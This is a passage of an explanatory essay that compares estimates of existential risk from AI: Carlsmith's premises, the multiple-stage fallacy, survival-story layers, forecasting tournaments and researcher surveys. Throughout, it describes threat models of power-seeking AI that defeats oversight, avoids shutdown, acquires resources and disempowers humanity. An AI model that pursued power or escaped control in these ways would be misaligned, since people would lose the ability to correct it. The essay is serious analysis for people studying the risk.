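If each of the six steps were given a 95% probability, the overall probability would be 74%, but few people feel comfortable being that sure of six claims about the future of technology. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, so breaking almost any event into enough steps will make it look unlikely, even if it later happens.

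Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

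Silver had probably pictured the later stages with the weak candidate of 2015 in mind. Winning the early contests showed that Trump was stronger than that, so each win was a reason to raise the probability of the next. It is hard to make this adjustment in advance, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one. The last stage also proved unnecessary, since Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

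One famous failed forecast doesn't show that the method is generally bad, and Arbital grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. If the result is wrong, either at least one probability was wrong or the event didn't require every stage. Yudkowsky recommends that nobody reason this way at all. That seems too strong, because someone who gives only a total has also made judgments about the steps, and nobody else can check them.

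Carlsmith accepts that his six premises could bias readers in these ways. He replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, that a flaw in one method doesn't make another better, and that some events do have many requirements. As a check, he divides the argument into three premises. He gives a 65% probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 35% that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% that the dangerous ones will disempower humans badly enough to count as an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%.

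This is less reassuring because the two estimates aren't independent. Carlsmith tried to make his figures consistent with each other, and by then he was used to thinking of the argument as six premises. He doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave his own figures for the three-premise version.

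| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | About 77% |

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls 77% a bit too low. He gave the numbers quickly, without fully correcting for the multiple-stage problem, and he thinks a catastrophe could happen even if not all three premises are true.

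The form of the argument can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because both used the same form. Expecting AI sooner explains little of the gap, since replacing Carlsmith's figure for that premise with Soares's 85% raises the total only to about 6%. Using Soares's figure for the last premise raises it to about 22%. Soares thinks a sufficiently good thinker could design tiny machines that spread silently and kill everyone at once, and that the thinking is the hard part. Carlsmith answered that such scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Rearranging the premises won't settle this disagreement, because it is about the world.

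Soares objects to the form of Carlsmith's argument, which treats catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for it to occur. Soares thinks that survival requires many things to go right, and that catastrophe is therefore disjunctive, meaning that it can happen in any of several ways.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar objection in his own review. He pointed out that players in a strategy board game think about reaching a position from which they will probably win, and he wanted people to think about AI this way too. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity. Lifland thinks they should instead ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody will ever deploy such a system.

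Suppose ten developers can build dangerous AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of never releasing it (invented numbers). The chance that none of them releases it is only about 35%. Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in too many other issues, such as misuse and disasters unrelated to AI.

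Lifland's figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, about six times Carlsmith's total, even though he gave the same figures for the first and last premises and none of his other four was more than double Carlsmith's. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at about 35% to 40%.

Starting from survival has its own bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways an event could happen can make it look too likely. If someone names six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 74%. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can make catastrophe look too unlikely when it requires many premises to hold, and too likely when any one of many routes is enough. Lifland's question is a good one, but a long list of dangers warrants as much suspicion as a long list of premises.

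### Survival stories as layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne organize their estimate around survival. They treat four survival stories as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough: technical plateau (the science is too hard), cultural plateau (a ban), alignment (harmless goals) and oversight (people catch and disable dangerous systems).

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The probability of that is found by multiplying the chance that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The figures below are the chances that several imaginary people in the paper give that each layer *works*.

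| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, but their estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of more than 6,500 because disagreements about the layers compound, as they do with Carlsmith's premises. The three philosophers think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable and that the risk is therefore significant.

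The method starts from survival, but it still treats destruction as the outcome that needs several things to happen, so its form is closer to Carlsmith's than to Soares's. The multiple-stage objection therefore applies to it too. Someone who assigned 50% to every premise and every layer would get 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% from these four layers, only because the four layers give fewer numbers to multiply.

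### The challenge to each layer

The case against a technical plateau is that AI is attracting huge amounts of money and talent, and that millions of human-level AIs might be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that developers could run short of human data for training language models, but think such obstacles matter more over decades than over the thousands of years their estimate covers.

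A cultural plateau would require a ban that lasts just as long. Countries would have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. The three philosophers think a frightening accident is one of the more plausible ways to get there, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. But car accidents kill over a million people a year and have not led to a ban on cars. For an accident to lead to a ban on AI, people would have to blame AI itself, rather than a human error or a flaw that a developer could fix.

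Their article appeared in 2025 in the first volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*, along with four replies. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that rapid automation could serve as the warning, because the social disruption might build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline, partly because of such worries, but one state's ban is a poor model for a global one. Fast automation would also make AI harder to remove.

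Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, agrees that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban. Politicians might try to follow the precautionary principle, which roughly means avoiding policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But the result depends on how they divide the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 200 new models adds a 0.05% risk of extinction. No single release looks worth banning, though together they carry a risk of almost 10%.

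She also finds it morally troubling to wait for an accident, because a regulator who neglected safety in the hope of a useful disaster would be using the victims merely as a means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want people to take advantage of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause them. That distinction is reasonable, but this layer still depends on an accident that is large enough to change policy and small enough to survive.

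Indifference to humans would be enough for alignment; AI would not have to love us. But companies will train AI to help them beat their rivals, and humans and AI systems may compete for resources and control. Indifference also might not last. If a developer built a superintelligence that left for space and didn't interfere with us, the developer would build another that it could use.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that none of this shows the conflict would be destructive. States have conflicting goals too, and they don't usually wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, which might not be true of humans and a superintelligence. They add that they never claimed to prove alignment will fail, and that instrumental convergence only has to lower its chance of success by a few percentage points.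 But a reduction that small would raise the total risk only slightly. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the estimated chance of successful alignment from 50% to 80%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%.

The main problem for oversight is that it has to keep working over time. Supervisors make mistakes and shutdown switches fail, so each new generation of AI would bring some risk. If a system proved safe, developers would take that as permission to build a more powerful one.

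Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% every year. This adds up to about 5% from 2021, when Carlsmith wrote, until 2070, and about 95% over 3,000 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the period an author chooses. A constant risk for 3,000 years is a strong assumption, though, since people who had managed powerful AI for several centuries would probably have become good at it.

### When the layers fail together

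The moderate optimist's 50% for oversight has to be the chance that oversight works if the science, politics and alignment have all gone badly. One can easily use its overall chance of working instead, which can change the estimate a lot.

Imagine that we live in one of two kinds of world and can't tell which. In an easy world, each layer works 90% of the time. In a hard world, each works 10% of the time. If the two are equally likely, each layer works half the time overall, so someone might multiply four 50% chances of failure and get 6.25%. But this treats the layers as unrelated. In an easy world, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and in a hard world with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. The correct total is:

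0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.6561 ≈ 0.33

The risk is about 33%, more than five times as high, although the chance that any single layer works hasn't changed. The risk is higher because each failure is evidence that the world is hard.

| Layer | Chance of working, knowing nothing about the others | Chance of working if every earlier layer failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 18% |
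| Third | 50% | 11% |
| Fourth | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the right-hand column gives the correct 33%, so multiplying stages works if each probability is conditional on the earlier results. Using the left-hand column repeats Silver's mistake of ignoring those results.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask for conditional figures and say that survival depends partly on whether the holes in each layer are independent of those in the others. They also give a reason to think some aren't. If AI systems are in strategic conflict with humanity, they will be harder both to align and to control. The hard-world problem is therefore realistic, though the size of the effect depends on the invented 90% and 10%.

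Correlation makes disaster more likely when several protections would all have to fail, but less likely when several people all have to behave well. If the ten developers in the earlier example all used the same safety methods, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance that all ten behaved well could be close to 90% instead of 35%.

### Who has to prove what

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne claim that their approach puts the burden of proof on the skeptic, who has to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories about its destruction. This is fair to a skeptic who claims to be nearly certain that we're safe. If the skeptic gives the two plateaus a combined 50% chance and wants the total risk to be below 5%, they have to give alignment or oversight at least a 90% chance of working, and they should be able to say why.

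It is less fair to someone who simply finds the evidence poor. Denying a premise turns it into a survival story, so both sides face the same questions in either form. Rewriting "AI will seek power" as "AI won't seek power" adds no evidence about which to believe.

The form of the argument determines how futures that nobody listed are counted. Suppose someone gives 10% to catastrophes she can describe and 70% to survival by routes she can describe, and doesn't know what to expect in the other 20%. Adding up the catastrophes gives a risk of 10%, while adding up the routes to survival and counting everything else as catastrophe gives 30%. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and her real estimate should be somewhere in between.

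Leonard Dung, a philosopher who also replied in the journal, says the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because the four survival stories may not cover every way to survive. He suggests combining it with more direct arguments that could give a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you listed illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you would rarely be wrong because of a reason you hadn't thought of. But we know a great deal about why people miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilization build superintelligence, so the comparison makes their list look more complete than it probably is.

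Dung has in mind an omitted possibility that, among many superhuman AIs, the aligned ones could restrain the others even though people couldn't. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story. In a simple version, each AI has an illustrative 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one AI, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain peacefully, about 30% of them are aligned, and humanity survives with roughly that share of the world's resources.

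They warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe limits their capabilities. Alignment could also succeed or fail for most systems together, as in the easy and hard worlds. If developers all use similar methods, there may be a 30% chance that nearly all the systems are aligned, rather than 30% of them being aligned.

If Vredenburgh's main objection is right, the method can also underestimate the risk. The model assumes that humanity survives if any one layer works, but a technical plateau wouldn't stop harms from weaker AI from accumulating until some shock makes society collapse. She would also count a future in which people survive with terribly low wellbeing as part of the risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI destroys humanity, even over several centuries, it was powerful enough that by their definition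 there was no plateau. This answer preserves the model but makes the first layer, a technical plateau, harder to satisfy. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can't simply use their confidence in that as the probability of a plateau, because a plateau also requires the AI we do get to be harmless for thousands of years.

### Which disagreements remain

Dung published his own version of the argument in 2024, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that people will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned, and that such AI will try to disempower us. He concludes that it will succeed, since it is capable of doing so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that denying any one of his premises produces a survival story. The three forms of the argument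 cover mostly the same questions, but at different steps.

| Question | Carlsmith | Dung | Survival stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build it? | Premise 1 | Premise 1 | Technical plateau |
| Will they choose to? | Premise 2 | Premise 2 | Cultural plateau |
| Will its goals lead it to seize power? | Premises 3 and 4 | Premises 3 and 4 | Alignment |
| Could people stop it? | Premises 4 and 5 | Part of what "capable" means | Oversight |
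| Would losing control be a catastrophe? | Premise 6 | Not a separate premise | Part of what "survival" means |

The last question is the easiest to overlook. Someone who doubts Carlsmith's sixth premise, as the superforecasters did, cannot record that doubt in any layer of the survival stories. In another article in the same volume, Andrea Sauchelli questions what such arguments assume about who "we" are. Löhr (2025) explains in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* that existential risk would need rethinking if future AI systems counted as part of "us" or as humanity's legitimate successors.

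The question of whether people could stop a dangerous system is harder to overlook, but it is easy to put in the wrong place. Someone who expects banks, armies and other AI systems to resist effectively can say that premise 5 of Carlsmith's argument is unlikely. To express the same doubt in Dung's version, they would have to say that AI capable of overcoming that resistance may not exist by 2100. They could then seem skeptical about technological progress, even if they expected AI to do nearly every job better than humans within twenty years.

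## What surveys and forecasting experiments show about the disagreement

Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions, doubt Carlsmith's premise 5 more than any other. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had a group of them review his report and combined their answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, paid for the project. Each figure below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

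| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
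| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their figures for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For premises 4 to 6, their figures multiply to 0.5%, a fiftieth of his 25%. So they thought it fairly likely that people would want to build systems that are hard to make safe, but they expected society to cope.

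Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, although their overall estimate was 1%. Such a gap can arise when figures are combined across a group. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each forecaster's figures gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The 1% is therefore a better guide to what the group believed.

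Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI. They estimated a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 40% is hard to reconcile with their 80% for premise 1, unless they thought AGI required much more capability than an APS system.

Carlsmith moved his estimate somewhat toward theirs, but not much. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to numbers alone from people whose track record is on shorter-run questions. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. These are reasonable grounds for not simply adopting their 1%, though Carlsmith has no track record on long-run questions either.

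### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already found a similar gap. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

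Experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much, although they had incentives to share convincing arguments. They often agreed about near-term AI developments. Their gap on risk was widest for AI, but experts also gave higher risk estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, so part of the AI gap may come from a general difference between people who study catastrophes and people who don't.

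The blogger Scott Alexander suggested another explanation. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The institute found them partly through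 Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

Participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls with someone from the other side. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. After eight weeks, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

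Even this small convergence came partly from the news rather than from the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers regard the result as moderate evidence against the view that the two sides just misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's position left out the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The concerned group's own account began with that claim, which is close to Soares's main objection to Carlsmith, so the skeptics may have missed something important.

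The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. This definition left out permanent AI rule over surviving humans, so the study doesn't show how much the groups disagreed about disempowerment.

Concerned participants and skeptics disagreed less about a catastrophe short of extinction, but they were still far apart. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Doubts about whether an AI could find and kill the last survivors therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

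### How the researchers scored a crux

The main aim was to find cruxes, which in this study were questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change people's views about the risk by 2100. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the value of information, which measures how much a person's belief would be expected to change if they learned the answer. They give one example of a fairly strong crux for each side.

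| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Probability that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

For the concerned participant, the event would be good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment. The skeptic's event would be bad news. In both columns, the two possible future beliefs have to average out to the current one:

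0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

If the person's two possible later estimates averaged 20%, they would already have a reason to lower their estimate to 20% today. A crux is valuable when its two answers would lead to very different beliefs and both are reasonably likely. An event that someone considers almost impossible scores badly, even if it would completely change their mind.

The examples match the best cruxes the study found for many participants. For at least half of each group, there was a question whose answer would be 5% to 10% as informative as hearing from an oracle whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

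A separate measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question is expected to change the gap between two people's views. The best question for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If a group did find this, the skeptics would become more worried, because they put little weight on theoretical arguments but took demonstrations seriously. If none did, the concerned group would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without this ability appearing.

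Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They had hoped to find better cruxes, and they invite readers to suggest some. They also point out that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would be expected to settle the disagreement, because if such a question existed, those people would already disagree less.

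Most of the strongest cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's cruxes were mainly about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics' were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power harmfully. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were weak cruxes, even though people often argue about them. Each group expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That could mean that people trust their peers to notice important evidence, or that they simply go along with them. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

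### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do serious damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

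The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population because of misalignment, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. This list is much broader than the study's definition of existential catastrophe, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the wider range of outcomes.

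Even so, many of the skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The dispute seems to be largely about how soon things could go badly wrong and whether people would have time to respond.

### What AI researchers say

Studies of 22 people can explore reasons in depth but are too small to show what a whole profession thinks. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences in 2023, and 10% replied.

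The researchers' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people probably answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion could double the median.

The 2024 answers varied widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives their quartiles as 1% and 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. An average of such different opinions doesn't represent a consensus, and a reader could cite either end of the range as what experts think.

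Only 10% of those invited responded, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection for the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a small group of very worried researchers didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show that the sample represents the whole industry. According to the report on the latest survey, its sample probably includes too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less.

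Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for asking about extinction in this way and reports the concern that speculative scenarios distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts points out that half its respondents saw questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction.

The survey's respondents were more worried about some other risks than about extinction. In the latest round, 83% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something they think is nearly certain.

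### Whether the skeptics just don't know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers an explanation for the spread. Field surveyed AI experts and found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes Field's results as two polarized camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

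If people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried. But concern could also lead people to learn the arguments, since those who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The other studies suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the lack of concern. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. The institute's skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their minds. They knew the arguments, but they were a small group chosen for their skepticism, so other people might respond differently.

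### Who answers, and to what question

People who choose to attend events about AI risk give very different answers from researchers in general. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, although the organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

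| Who answered | Year | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | 10% |
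| 59 people at a summit on existential security | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard | Published 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% |

None of these groups is neutral. People become AI safety researchers because they think the risk is serious, and people who dismiss the subject don't attend summits about it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where things usually change slowly, which may make them too quick to expect slow change from AI. Averaging the groups wouldn't remove these biases, since the result would depend on how many people from each group we included.

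The medians are also answers to different questions. AI Impacts admits it's unclear how much of its respondents' probability is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Other surveys set a much lower threshold for harm than any in the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic harm" within five years. One example of catastrophic harm was a loss of more than $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's premise 4, so these figures are little evidence about whether AI will end humanity.

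Small changes in wording can matter just as much. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version had a median of 5%. One narrower version asked only about catastrophes from people's inability to control AI, and the other asked only about the next 100 years. One of these two had a median of 10%, which is logically inconsistent because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

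Timing questions have the same problem on a larger scale, as they did in the 2017 survey that Carlsmith used. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for a 50% chance of automation was 2042 when the question was about every task and 2098 when it was about every occupation. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a similar comparison in the 2023 survey gave a gap of more than 69 years.

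The largest effect came from a test the Forecasting Research Institute reported with its 2022 tournament. Researchers showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that someone who believes the risk is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair defense of the median, but some people who write 1% may well mean something far smaller.

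Sometimes results are misreported even when the question is clear. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, but an expected share of the panel isn't a probability. If every member were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would also be certain that most of the panel wouldn't. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

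Agreement on an estimate doesn't show that it is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models gave a mean answer of 10.2% to the AI Impacts question, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers' answers varied five times as much. But developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models' agreement may only reflect what people have written.

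### The missing track record

We could ignore these problems if we knew which forecasters tended to be right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

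This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. It has much less effect on their estimate of the risk, because they already expected AI to become very capable. If we treat Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keep the superforecasters' other estimates, their 1% risk estimate rises only to about 1.4%. Their estimate is low mostly because they are confident that people would contain the damage and keep control, which a mathematics competition doesn't test.

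Faster progress could still raise the risk indirectly by leaving people less time to prepare. The superforecasters may also have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics because they generally expect the world to change slowly. If so, the same expectation might affect their view of how quickly people could lose control of AI. But people who always expect dramatic change will look wise when it happens, whether or not they are good at judging the risk of catastrophe.

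Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that are resolved within two years. In one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Experts have done better than simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but their forecasts were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts are when they extend to 2100.

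The institute is trying to build a better record by asking its panel for specific predictions about AI and scoring them as the outcomes become known. In late spring 2026, it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr published in Greek, calls these polls the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI's effects. It concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still disturbingly high. Scoring the panel's nearer-term predictions will show who understands AI progress, but the catastrophe question may go unresolved for decades.

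Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the argument either. Suppose someone today thinks the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are equally likely to be the right figure. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the skeptics' figure becomes more credible, but only slightly:

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 0.56

The concerned group also expected humanity to survive, giving it an 80% chance, so survival would be only weak evidence against their view. A catastrophe would be very strong evidence that they were right, but there might be no survivors to revise their beliefs.

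## The main worldviews and what each assumes

People can argue about AI risk for months and barely change their minds, partly because they disagree about much more than one premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems almost tautological to the people who hold it.

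Four worldviews account for most of the public debate.

| Worldview | Carlsmith's premises | Who has to prove what | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by default | Accepts all six, most of them with near certainty | Developers must show that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it | An international ban |
| Serious but manageable risk | Gives each a probability, and thinks good choices can lower several of them | Developers must show that their most capable models are safe enough | Testing, outside evaluators and slower progress |
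| Normal technology | Accepts that AI will keep improving, but doubts that it will escape control | Anyone who says AI is an exception to the history of technology | Resilience |
| Present harms first | Rejects them as speculative, or declines to make them a priority | Anyone who wants attention for a danger nobody has seen | Rules for existing AI and the companies that own it |

### Catastrophe by default

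In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods and today's understanding of AI, it will kill everyone. They don't say when this will happen. Nor do they think safe superintelligence is impossible, only that nobody is close to knowing how to build it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody understands the result well enough to say what it wants.
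2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but probably not the intended ones. This is where the authors rely on the comparison with evolution.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for us, because keeping people healthy and free is almost never the best way to achieve something else.
4. It would win any conflict. A beginner playing against a chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win.
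5. Humanity gets only one attempt, because nobody will be left to fix a mistake.

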